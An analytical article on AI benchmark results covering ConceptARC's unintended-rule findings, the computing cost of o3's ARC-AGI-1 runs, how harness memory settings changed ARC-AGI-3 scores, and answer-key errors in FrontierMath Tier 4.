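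Nearly a third of o3's correct grids in its best run came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. o3's four-point lead disappears if only correct grids with an intended rule are counted. By that measure, o3 solved about 53% of the items, while people solved at least 54%, and about 67% if their unclassified rules resembled the classified ones.

Accuracy overstated the models' grasp of the concepts in text but understated it in images. With images, o3's accuracy fell to 5.6%, and the other two models did slightly worse. But o3 stated the intended rule for about 30% of the items, according to the paper's percentages. When it could run Python, it produced the correct grid for 29.2% of the items and stated the intended rule for 40.0%. The models often misread the size of a grid or misplaced an object, so they failed on puzzles whose rule they had worked out.

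These findings depend on human judgement and on the models' own explanations. Four people independently classified 192 of the rules and agreed about 85% of the time. The stated rule matched the grid in more than 90% of cases, so it is a reasonable guide to how the model reached its answer, though the model could have used a different method from the one it described.

### Can an unintended rule be a good one?

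A defender of the models can reply that an unintended rule may be a valid abstraction, since a few demonstrations rarely determine a single rule and the designer's choice is no more correct than others that fit. Beger and colleagues agree that unintended rules are not incorrect. The models also received numbers, so the order of the numbers was a real feature of their input, whereas people saw only colours. Nobody has tested whether people given the same rows of digits would take the same shortcuts.

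The results for the test grids weaken this defence. In o3's best run, the output grid was correct for about 97% of the items where the model gave an intended rule and about 61% of those where it gave an unintended one. This gap is partly built into the scoring, since the designer's rule determines which grid counts as correct. But solvers of ARC-style puzzles are meant to find the simplest explanation in terms of objects, positions and other basic notions, and people usually found it. A rule that relies on green happening to be coded as 3 and magenta as 6 would fail if someone changed the puzzle's colours, while "remove the top and bottom objects" would still work.

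An unintended rule that works is evidence that o3 could find a pattern in unfamiliar data, but it counts against the claim that o3 had acquired the human concept and could use it elsewhere.

### Many tests of the same rule

A single test grid is a poor indication of whether a solver has worked out the rule. Mondorf and colleagues therefore wrote a program to generate new puzzles and used it to make 100 tasks for each of the 16 concepts. Every task has three demonstrations and ten test inputs. They reviewed all 1,600 tasks by hand and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous.

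The best of the open-weight models they tested, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, answered 63.5% of the test inputs correctly. It solved at least one input in 93.2% of tasks but all ten in only 23.2%. If it had known the rule for some tasks and not for others, and had always applied the rules it knew correctly, it would have solved all ten inputs in close to 63% of tasks. If each answer had independently had a 63.5% chance of being correct, it would have solved all ten in about 1%. The actual result lies between the two, so the model seems to have had a reliable rule for some tasks and, for many others, a partial rule or trouble applying it. Faulty puzzles are an unlikely explanation, since at least one model solved all ten inputs in 69% of tasks.

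Mondorf and colleagues also looked inside the models. Each layer of a model's network turns a puzzle's text into a long list of numbers, and similar lists suggest that the model treats two puzzles alike. The researchers measured how often a puzzle's list was closer to that of another puzzle with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, than to that of a puzzle with a different operation. Chance would give 50%. In Qwen3.5-27B, the figure peaked at 73.4%, and it was still 71.6% when the comparison used only puzzles that looked alike. The figure was lower, at 64.5% in the same layer, when puzzles were grouped by the benchmark's concepts, such as "inside and outside".

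This is evidence that the models don't respond only to surface patterns. They appear to represent what a puzzle does to its objects, even when the details differ. But the result is a correlation, and the researchers did not test whether changing these representations would change the answers.

They also trained a small network, with about 18 million parameters, on only the demonstrations. With three demonstrations per task, it answered 17.6% of the test inputs correctly. With 24 per task, it answered 77.4% correctly and solved 58.3% of tasks completely, beating every large model in the study. The large models had only three demonstrations of each rule, so the comparison isn't fair to them, but it shows how much a model can achieve by practising specific rules, without any wider ability.

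*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on five uses of each rule. A model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether new examples followed it, invent an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. On ARC-AGI-1's public training tasks, the five models tested passed all five parts 25 to 52 percentage points less often than they produced the correct grid. On 50 new tasks, they passed all five parts 1% to 8% of the time.

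Any solver will pass all five tests less often than one, so part of this drop is expected. On 20 tasks that GPT-5.4 had already passed, it failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when it tried each of the five uses once, and in 20.2% when it repeated a typical use five times. Most of these failures therefore look like unreliability rather than an inability to apply the rule in a new way. The study also has no human scores for the five-part test, so it cannot show that people would do much better.

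Sometimes a model wrote a program that solved the original puzzle, but the model then made a mistake in another part. On the ARC-AGI-1 tasks, the program's output matched the mistaken answer only 21.1% of the time. Most of these mistakes therefore can't be defended as the result of consistently following a valid but unintended rule.

None of these three studies tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. The two ConceptARC studies covered three commercial models from 2025 and a range of open-weight models, many of them much smaller than the leading systems. It is still unknown how often a model that scores 95% on ARC-AGI-2 relies on unintended rules.

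## Does a high score count if it took enormous computation?

A model's score can depend partly on how much computation its testers allow, even when the questions are new and the model has had no special practice. On ARC-AGI-1, o3 scored about 12 points higher with 1,024 attempts per puzzle than with six, and used about 170 times as many tokens. One objection to such results is that an ability that costs thousands of dollars per puzzle is too expensive to matter, though falling prices could answer this. Another objection, which could remain even if prices fell, is that if intelligence means solving problems efficiently, a solution that takes enormous computation shows less of it.

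### How computation raises a score

The simplest way to use more computation is to let a model reason for longer. It can then work through a problem in smaller steps, detect a mistake and start again. The released o3, for example, did better on ARC-AGI-1 at medium reasoning effort than at low.

A tester can also have the model try the same problem many times. If each attempt has a chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

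1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 63% after 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and about 95% after 300. These figures apply only where a reliable checker, such as a program that runs code against tests or verifies a formal proof, can pick out the right answer from the wrong ones.

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, cites AlphaCode, DeepMind's program-writing system. Its accuracy rose from nearly zero with one try to over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. If every problem had been equally hard for AlphaCode, a success rate of 15% after 1,000 tries would have risen to practically 100% after a million. The much slower rise implies that many problems were far harder for it than others, or beyond it altogether, in which case no number of tries would help.

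Without a checker, testers often take the most common answer from many attempts. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 40% of its attempts and one particular wrong answer in 30%. A single attempt will probably fail, but a vote over 1,000 attempts will almost certainly be right. If the percentages are swapped, the vote will almost certainly be wrong, and more attempts make that more certain. If the model is right in only 1% of attempts, voting works only if the wrong answers are so varied that each one appears less than 1% of the time.

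Majority voting, which picks the most common answer from many attempts, stops helping once that answer has settled for each question. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which METR quotes, found that the share of problems with at least one correct attempt kept growing as the number of attempts rose ten-thousandfold, while majority voting levelled off after several hundred attempts.

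ARC gives solvers no way to check their answers for the test grid. If Nathan Lambert was right that o3's answers were chosen by majority vote, the correct grid must have been o3's most common or second most common answer on most puzzles, since ARC Prize allows two answers. The 87.5% score would then be better evidence of ability than if a checker had picked out one grid that happened to be right among 1,024 attempts.

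### What o3's run cost

The 1,024-sample run on the 100 semi-private tasks used 5.7 billion tokens, or 57 million per task. OpenAI never sold this version of o3, so ARC Prize estimated its cost from another model's price, and has revised the estimate twice.

| Price per million tokens | In use from | Six samples, per task | 1,024 samples, per task | 1,024 samples, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
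| $60 | December 2024 | $20 | $3,420 | $342,000 |
| $600 (o1-pro) | March 2025 | $201 | $34,200 | $3.42 million |
| $80 (o3-pro) | December 2025 | $27 | $4,560 | $456,000 |

In December 2024 ARC Prize gave a cost only for the six-sample setting, which was $6,677 for the 400 public tasks, or $60 per million tokens. It said the larger setting had used roughly 172 times as much computation, so Simon Willison multiplied the two numbers and estimated that the larger run on the public tasks cost $1.15 million. But that run used 9.5 billion tokens, only about 86 times as many as the smaller one, so at $60 per million tokens it would have cost about $570,000.

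In March 2025, ARC Prize switched to estimating o3's cost from the price of o1-pro, then OpenAI's most expensive model. Mike Knoop said o1-pro was a closer comparison because of the amount of test-time compute o3 had used, in an article reproduced by BusinessGhana (*OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*). This is not a strong reason, because the token count already includes all 1,024 samples. A higher price per token would be right only if each token had cost more to produce. In December 2025, ARC Prize adopted the $80 price of o3-pro, but its table row for the six-sample run on the public tasks still shows the older, much higher cost.

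ARC Prize's leaderboard leaves out systems that cost $10,000 or more to run. The 1,024-sample run of o3 exceeded that limit at every price in the table, so the revised estimate did not push it over. Sherwood News's report could suggest otherwise, because it mentioned the new estimate of up to $30,000 a puzzle together with the absence of o3's winning score from the chart. The revision mattered only for the six-sample run, which had qualified for first place at a price of $60 but would have cost about $20,000 at o1-pro's price. Knoop said that ARC Prize had kept o3 on the leaderboard, labelled as a preview, until OpenAI announced a price. At $80, the six-sample run is within the limit again.

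ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task. At the $80 price, o3 cost about five times that with six samples and about 900 times that with 1,024. The larger run solved about 12 more puzzles for an extra $453,000, or roughly $38,000 per additional puzzle.

### Is the ability too expensive to matter?

ARC Prize predicted in December 2024 that the cost would fall quickly. By April 2025, according to The Decoder, OpenAI's small o4-mini model could score 21% on ARC-AGI-1 for about five cents a task, while o1-pro had cost about $11 a task for a similar result. In 2026 Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% at a reported $0.52 a task, a tenth of what ARC Prize had paid people.

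That is less than one eight-thousandth of what o3 cost for its 87.5%, a far steeper fall than usual. According to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimate in *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026) that the cost of a fixed level of performance falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, $4,560 would fall to about $350 after one year and $27 after two. Much of the difference comes from o3's larger run, where nearly all the money went to the last 12 points. Compared with the six-sample run, the price fell only about fiftyfold. Practice on ARC-like puzzles may account for some of the rest.

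For some uses, a high price per attempt hardly matters, even before it falls. A mathematician, for example, needs to find a proof only once, whereas *Large Language Monkeys* concerned problems in bulk. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) compares models with human experts by the expected cost of a correct answer, which for a model is the cost of one attempt divided by its chance of success. At ten cents per attempt and a 1% success rate, a correct answer costs $10 on average, which is cheap if an expert would charge $1,000 and checking is easy.

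The practical complaint is stronger against the newest results. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark was rising 3- to 18-fold a year, even as older levels of performance became cheaper. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much of it, the record costs ten times as much. A record score is therefore poor evidence of what most people can afford to use when it is set, though it is better evidence of what they will be able to afford a year or two later.

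### Two estimates of the price of performance

Gundlach and colleagues estimated how the cost of reaching a given benchmark score changed between April 2024 and November 2025, multiplying the tokens each model used by the lowest available price per token. The cost fell about fivefold a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions, and about twelvefold on a mock version of the AIME. The researchers had too little data on SWE-bench Verified to rule out an increase. On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest.

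Some of this fall comes from competition and cheaper hardware. To exclude these, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which leave less room for profit because any company can host them, and adjusted for hardware improvements. The remaining fall was about threefold per year, which they attribute to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives their GPQA figure half the weight in its estimate of efficiency progress. But the figure covers only models that beat earlier ones on score or price. Across all open-weight models in the data, the measured fall in the price of a given GPQA score was too small to rule out no fall at all.

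*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the list price per token at a constant level of capability fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. This is much slower than a fivefold fall in a year, which would be a drop of 80%.

The studies' different units can't easily explain the gap between them. Zhu priced tokens, while Gundlach and colleagues priced whole benchmark runs. Newer models tend to write more tokens per question, so the price of a run should fall more slowly than the price of a token. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their estimates are lower than those of Epoch AI, which had earlier found that the price per token at fixed performance fell 9- to 900-fold a year.

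The choice of models and months matters more. Gundlach and colleagues' main estimates follow the models that offered the best value so far, while Zhu's index averages over all models on sale, including those that were worse and more expensive than others available. When Zhu followed only the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, the price fell by 37% a year for a middling level and 57% for a higher one. This explains only part of the gap between the estimates. The periods also overlap by only 11 months, and Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026.

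Zhu also combined results from 64 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. Six of the benchmarks that anchor this scale showed patterns consistent with contamination. Leaving them out barely changed the ranking of the models, but under a common correction for measurement error it cut the estimated price fall from about 53% a year to 30%. If leaked answers raise newer models' scores, those models can reach the same score with less ability, so the falling price of that score exaggerates progress. Epoch AI's newer study offers similar evidence. According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, costs fell faster on benchmarks without randomised elements, which developers can more easily train for.

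Zhu does not contradict Gundlach and colleagues on the price of a completed task. The first version of Zhu's paper reported a per-task result, but the revised version withdraws it. Artificial Analysis had counted each model's tokens only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to assume the same counts for earlier months. Under that assumption, the price rose or fell depending on the method, and no estimate ruled out zero change. The studies that follow the cheapest capable model are more relevant to whether an expensive ability soon becomes affordable, because a buyer can choose that model.

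Fortune (2026) reported that, according to Ramp, a corporate spending platform, the price American businesses actually paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to 68 cents in September. The leading models' share of usage also fell, so part of the saving may come from businesses choosing weaker models.

### Does a costly solution show less intelligence?

The conceptual objection rests on Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill. After o3's result, ARC Prize required every reported score to include efficiency, with cost as a provisional first measure. But how efficient a solver is can depend on which resource is measured.

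| Per ARC-AGI-1 task | People | o3, six samples | o3, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money, at $80 per million tokens | About $5 | $27 | $4,560 |
| Time | About 30 seconds | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Demonstrations of the rule | A few | The same few | The same few |
| Attempts before answering | Unknown | 6 | 1,024 |

People also use far less energy than o3. ARC Prize estimated a person's consumption at a few cents' worth per task. o3 and people used the same number of demonstrations, though o3 also had the advantage of its earlier training. The number of attempts is the hardest to compare, because people also try out and discard ideas that nobody counts. ARC-AGI-3 uses another measure, the number of moves.

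Money is the least convincing measure of intelligence. On 30 July 2026, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced an 80% price cut for GPT-5.6 Luna, which made the model five times cheaper but not five times more intelligent. The number of examples and the amount of prior practice a model needs are closer to what Chollet meant, and o3's weakness on those measures has little to do with how much it cost to run.

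Another complaint is that companies are buying higher scores rather than building better models. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by measuring how fast scores rose when spending stayed the same. Among the best-value models, holding spending constant roughly halved the yearly improvement on GPQA Diamond. A score of 50% would rise to about 66% in a year with constant spending, compared with about 79% without that restriction. The restriction made much less difference on the mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified.

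Greater spending on computation therefore explains a good part of the progress on one benchmark, but scores on all three also rose without it. METR also cites work by McFadyen and colleagues, who found that newer models improved mainly by solving more tasks, and more reliably, rather than by solving the same tasks with less computation. If an older model could not do a task with any amount of computation, a newer model's success is evidence of a new ability, even if it took enormous computation. It shows that AI systems can do the task, but not that they can do it as efficiently as people.

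## Does a score belong to the model or to the software around it?

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, is a set of small games without instructions. It measures efficiency in moves instead of money. That summer, OpenAI nearly tripled one model's score on the public games by changing what the harness, the software around the model, let it remember. OpenAI and ARC Prize then disagreed about which score to treat as the model's own.

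### How the games work

Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. Every game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine rules the player learned earlier.

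ARC Prize built 135 games: 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this threshold and doesn't mean that a typical person can finish them all. The public games are easier, and ARC Prize keeps scores on them off its official leaderboard. To show how little such a score can mean, it released a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying people's moves.

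The score for a level is

(h / a)²,

where a is the number of moves the AI made and h is the human baseline, roughly the median among the people who finished that level. A model that takes 20 moves where people took 10 gets 25%, and one that takes 50 gets 4%, at which point ARC Prize stops the attempt to save money. A cap just above 100% prevents one lucky shortcut from making up for failures elsewhere. Later levels also count for more: in a six-level game, the first is worth 1/21 of the total and the last 6/21.

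At the launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. A model that finished only the first level of a six-level game, as efficiently as people, would get about 5% for that game, and doing this in one game out of ten would be enough for about 0.5% overall.

The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, and describes what went wrong in 160 replays. In one game, Opus finished the first level in 37 moves on the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. That level could be passed despite the mistake, but the next one required pushing shapes into place, and Opus never recovered. GPT-5.5 was more likely to find the right idea but less likely to stick with it. In another game, it identified that the pieces moved as mirror images, but then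 moved on to comparing the game with Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

### What the official harness discarded

ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt and no tools because it had seen how much a specially built harness, the software around a model, could raise scores. Researchers at Duke University had built one around three of the public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize concluded that scores from such a harness mostly measure its builders' ingenuity, and that the format in which models received the games was not holding them back. The second conclusion is less certain because the Duke harness also let the model run code to search its record of earlier moves, so better memory may have contributed to the 97.1%.

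In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official test, while Claude Opus 5 set a record of 30.2%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes Sol's low score to two features of the harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One frame has 4,096 cells, so the window held at most 42 frames. The sixth level of one public game takes about 50 moves, so the start of the level would drop out of the window before a model could finish it.

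OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used a sixth as many output tokens.

Those two figures are for the public games, but the official 7.8% is for the semi-private ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's official 30.2%, though the two scores come from different games and different harnesses. If the settings had helped Sol as much on the semi-private games, it would have scored about 22% there, still behind Opus 5.

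### Chollet's rule

ARC Prize first replied that its official scores used a standard set-up without any provider's special settings, to keep the comparison fair. Chollet then ruled out any harness that was "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contained knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings that a company had not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers could use. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies might make comparisons less equal, but thought this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported."

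Results from other harnesses show why Chollet wanted a rule. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports that an agent running on GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels of the public games, on which OpenAI had measured scores of 13.3% and 38.3%. Bedi's software lets agents learn from one another's manuals, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash reached 96.42% after learning from GPT-5.6's manuals. A game is no longer unfamiliar to an agent that has a manual for it, so Chollet's rule would exclude Gemini's result.

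Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* credits the score in its title to the same minimal harness that developers use in commercial products. This case is harder to classify because the harness is neither specific to the benchmark nor a setting offered by the model's developer. Outsiders also can't easily check such claims on new games because ARC Prize does not release the semi-private and private games for general academic use (*Schema*, 2026).

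### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses on 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI launched the model. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning, in a form ARC Prize cannot read, and compacts long conversations. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the Standard harness and 99.9%, at a lower cost, with the Provider Adapter.

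| | Games | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, history compacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | 62.7% | 99.9% |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Astra's score of 99.9% next to 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Opus 5. A footnote discloses that Astra ran with two changed settings, but the comparison still credits the new model with an improvement that came partly from the harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the like-for-like scores are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol, and admits that TNW's launch coverage made the same mistake.

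TNW's headline gives the software too much credit. In OpenAI's July test, Sol had the same two kinds of memory aid and scored only 38.3%, even though the games were easier. Under the Standard harness, replacing Sol with Astra added about 55 points, more than the 37 that Astra gained from the adapter. The extra memory helped both models, but Astra made much better use of it.

ARC Prize also varied how much Astra reasoned before each move. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% under the Standard harness and 96.7% under the adapter. It should have had little hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting, so most of the gain probably came from how the adapter handled the game's history. The result supports OpenAI's complaint about the July test, though it suggests the lost history may have mattered more than the lost reasoning.

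### Should a model's memory count?

A person playing one of these games remembers the previous level, and why they pressed the last key, without help from software. Under the Standard harness, a model is more like a player who forgets their reasoning after each move and has to rely on notes. Letting the model keep its reasoning removes a handicap that the human testers did not have. OpenAI also trains and sells its models to work with retained reasoning, so the adapter score is closer to the performance a customer would get.

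Memory software can also give a model an advantage over the human testers, who had no notepad. A stored history may hold the exact coordinates of every object many moves back. Tools add to this advantage. In a third harness, Astra could run code, and for one game it wrote a maze solver, then added programs for combat and for predicting the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

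The boundary between a model and the software around it is not fixed. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that step-by-step reasoning started as a technique that outsiders applied to language models, before OpenAI built it into o1. It predicts that the best ideas from today's harnesses will likewise move into models. The official test has never isolated a bare model either, because a company may run its own tools on the servers that answer ARC Prize's requests.

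Comparing companies still requires a common interface. If each company chooses its own settings, a higher score may reflect better memory software or more effort spent finding the right settings. But an identical interface disadvantages some models more than others. A model that keeps its plans in hidden reasoning loses more under the Standard harness than one that usually writes them out, so the score partly measures note-taking. Astra was good at note-taking and invented a compact notation for each game, with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which recorded the time, its position and that it was carrying nothing.

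The adapter score is therefore the better evidence on whether an AI system can learn unfamiliar games as efficiently as people. The Standard score is better evidence of how far Astra had advanced beyond Sol or Opus 5, because all three played the semi-private games under that harness.

### Fewer moves than people

With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected that even an AI that solved a game would need far more exploration than a person, so action efficiency would continue to separate humans from machines.

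The early evidence had pointed that way. StochasticGoose won a preview competition in 2025 with a score of 12.58%. The program learned which moves would change the picture and then tried as many of them as it could. ARC Prize says that brute-force programs still waste moves, but that leading models' results are more all-or-nothing. Once these models understand a game's rules, they generally finish it about as efficiently as people do.

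Astra's advantage in moves does not mean it learns twice as fast as a person in every sense. It could reason at length before each move without penalty, and reasoning can replace exploration. The human testers earned $5 for each game they finished, however many moves they took, so they had little reason to plan when they could find out by pressing a key. According to OpenAI's July article, the models weren't told how they would be scored either. The human baseline also excludes people who failed a level. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. If that is right, Astra's 62.7% on harder games was already above the average tester's score, even with the Standard harness.

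### The "AGI era"

OpenAI made a much larger claim for Astra. At the launch news conference, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people might one day date the creation of AGI to about that time, and added, "I think it might be about this model," according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI." When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it had said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The test covers only games with fixed rules and definite goals, so it doesn't show whether Astra could learn a job with unclear aims. As with ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize contributed to some of the confusion between high scores and AGI. *ARC-AGI-3* says the official leaderboard should help the public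 sense how close models are to human-level general intelligence. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, also described Astra as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark" in a quotation he gave for OpenAI's announcement.

Other scores in the announcement also changed during the day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies. Astra's reported hallucination rate fell from 4.2% to 2%, then returned to 4.2%. On FrontierMath's hardest tier, the figure for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 dropped from 87.8% to 78%, then rose to 83%. Two Anthropic scores on a health benchmark rose. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy saw a risk of companies rerunning tests under different conditions to get better numbers, while Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI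 thought last-minute changes were normal.

The ARC-AGI-3 figure was 98.6% in the draft OpenAI sent to journalists. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% for Astra at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI probably just switched to the best of the six adapter runs. The switch added about one point, which matters far less than the choice of harness.

### Results since September

Other companies soon caught up. ARC Prize's results table, with entries up to 20 November 2026, lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%. Near-perfect scores are not limited to OpenAI's models or its memory settings.

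Smaller and open models remained far behind. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 5.81%, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82%, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55%, although Inkling had scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2. If ARC Prize ran these models only under the Standard harness and the leaders under the adapter, part of the gap comes from the software. The software is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since Astra scored at least 17.5% under the Standard harness at every level of reasoning effort.

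Systems built for ARC Prize's own competition, which run offline, have also made slower progress. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, a paper from November 2026, lists an official score of 16.53 on the competition's hidden games. It argues that scores are limited by how well a system perceives objects in a grid of numbers, rather than how well it plans. ARC Prize had dismissed perception as a limit for the leading models, based on the Duke experiment. Both claims may be right, because a small offline system can lack an ability that a much larger model already has.

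## What does saturation of a benchmark mean?

Five models from three companies now score above 97% on ARC-AGI-3, so the benchmark does little to distinguish them. Scores can stop rising because AI has mastered the tested ability, which is how people often interpret saturation, or because the answer key is wrong. On a small test, the gaps between the leading models can also be no larger than chance would produce. The history of FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, shows how difficult it can be to tell which of these has happened.

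### Faulty answers and small samples

Suppose a share e of a benchmark's questions has faulty answers that no competent solver would give. A model that solves a share p of the sound questions then scores

(1 − e)p,

and even a perfect solver can't exceed 1 − e. If 40% of the answers are faulty, a model that solves 95% of the sound questions scores only 57%, and the other questions look too hard for it. In practice the limit is less strict, because models can pass some broken tasks, as they did on SWE-bench Pro.

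Epoch AI may have run into such a limit in October 2025. Its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* combined the results of many runs. GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts at the benchmark, but Epoch had already seen all but one of those problems solved in other runs. Eight months later, Epoch announced that 42% of FrontierMath's problems had contained errors, so some problems that had looked out of reach probably had wrong answers in the key. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes a public problem with a mistake in its wording. Several models had correctly answered the question as written, but their answer didn't match the key.

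Chance limits what a score can show even when every answer is correct. For a score p on n questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

A model that scores 76% on 100 tasks might solve anywhere from roughly 68% to 84% of similar tasks. Quadrupling the number of tasks to 400 would only halve that margin of error.

When two models take the same test, only the questions that one solves and the other fails help rank them. A lead of 80 to 76 might come from seven questions that only the first model solved and three that only the second solved. Two equally good models would split ten such questions at least this unevenly about a third of the time.

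### Tier 4 from 5% to 97.6%

Epoch released Tier 4 on 11 July 2025 with 50 problems. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026) reports that most of the problem-writers were mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers, who spent several weeks on a short piece of research and then turned the result into a question a computer could mark. Models had solved only three problems across all their runs, and those solutions relied on assumptions that were correct but not fully justified. Epoch's website said AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

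The best score at launch was about 5%. Days later, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported 6.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini, or three of the 48 problems that Epoch kept private. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved six problems in each of two runs, and eight different problems across both. Gemini 3 Pro reached 19%, although Epoch had to mark three problems wrong because of connection errors. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 problems, including four that no model had solved before (Epoch AI, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*). It did better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI could not see than on the others, so leaked solutions are unlikely to explain the record. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* then reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro.

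In May 2026 Google's AI co-mathematician, a system of cooperating agents, scored 48%. AgentWiki's *Frontier Math*, a second-hand source, compares this with 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, so the software around the model seems to have mattered a lot too.

| System | Problem set | Problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Original | 3 of 48 | 6.3% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 6 of 48 | 13% |
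| Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 9 of 48 | 19% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Original | 15 of 48 | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 18 of 48 | 38% |
| AI co-mathematician | Original | 23 of 48 | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 36 of 41 | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 40 of 41 | 97.6% |

The break in the table comes from an audit. OpenAI had found more errors than expected while testing its models. According to henry, Epoch AI then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to look for suspect problems, and mathematicians reviewed them one by one. Epoch published the outcome on 12 June. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that it corrected 135 of the 350 problems across all four tiers and removed 12. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed seven. Two of the remaining 43 are public, so official scores are out of 41 and each problem is worth 2.4 percentage points.

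### What the correction changed

Fable 5 scored 88% about a month after the co-mathematician scored 48%, but the 40-point difference doesn't measure progress, because the audit changed or removed up to 19 of the 48 private problems. If all 23 problems the co-mathematician solved were among the other 29, it had already solved 79% of the sound problems, and the correction explains most of the difference. If some of the 23 were faulty, the correction explains less.

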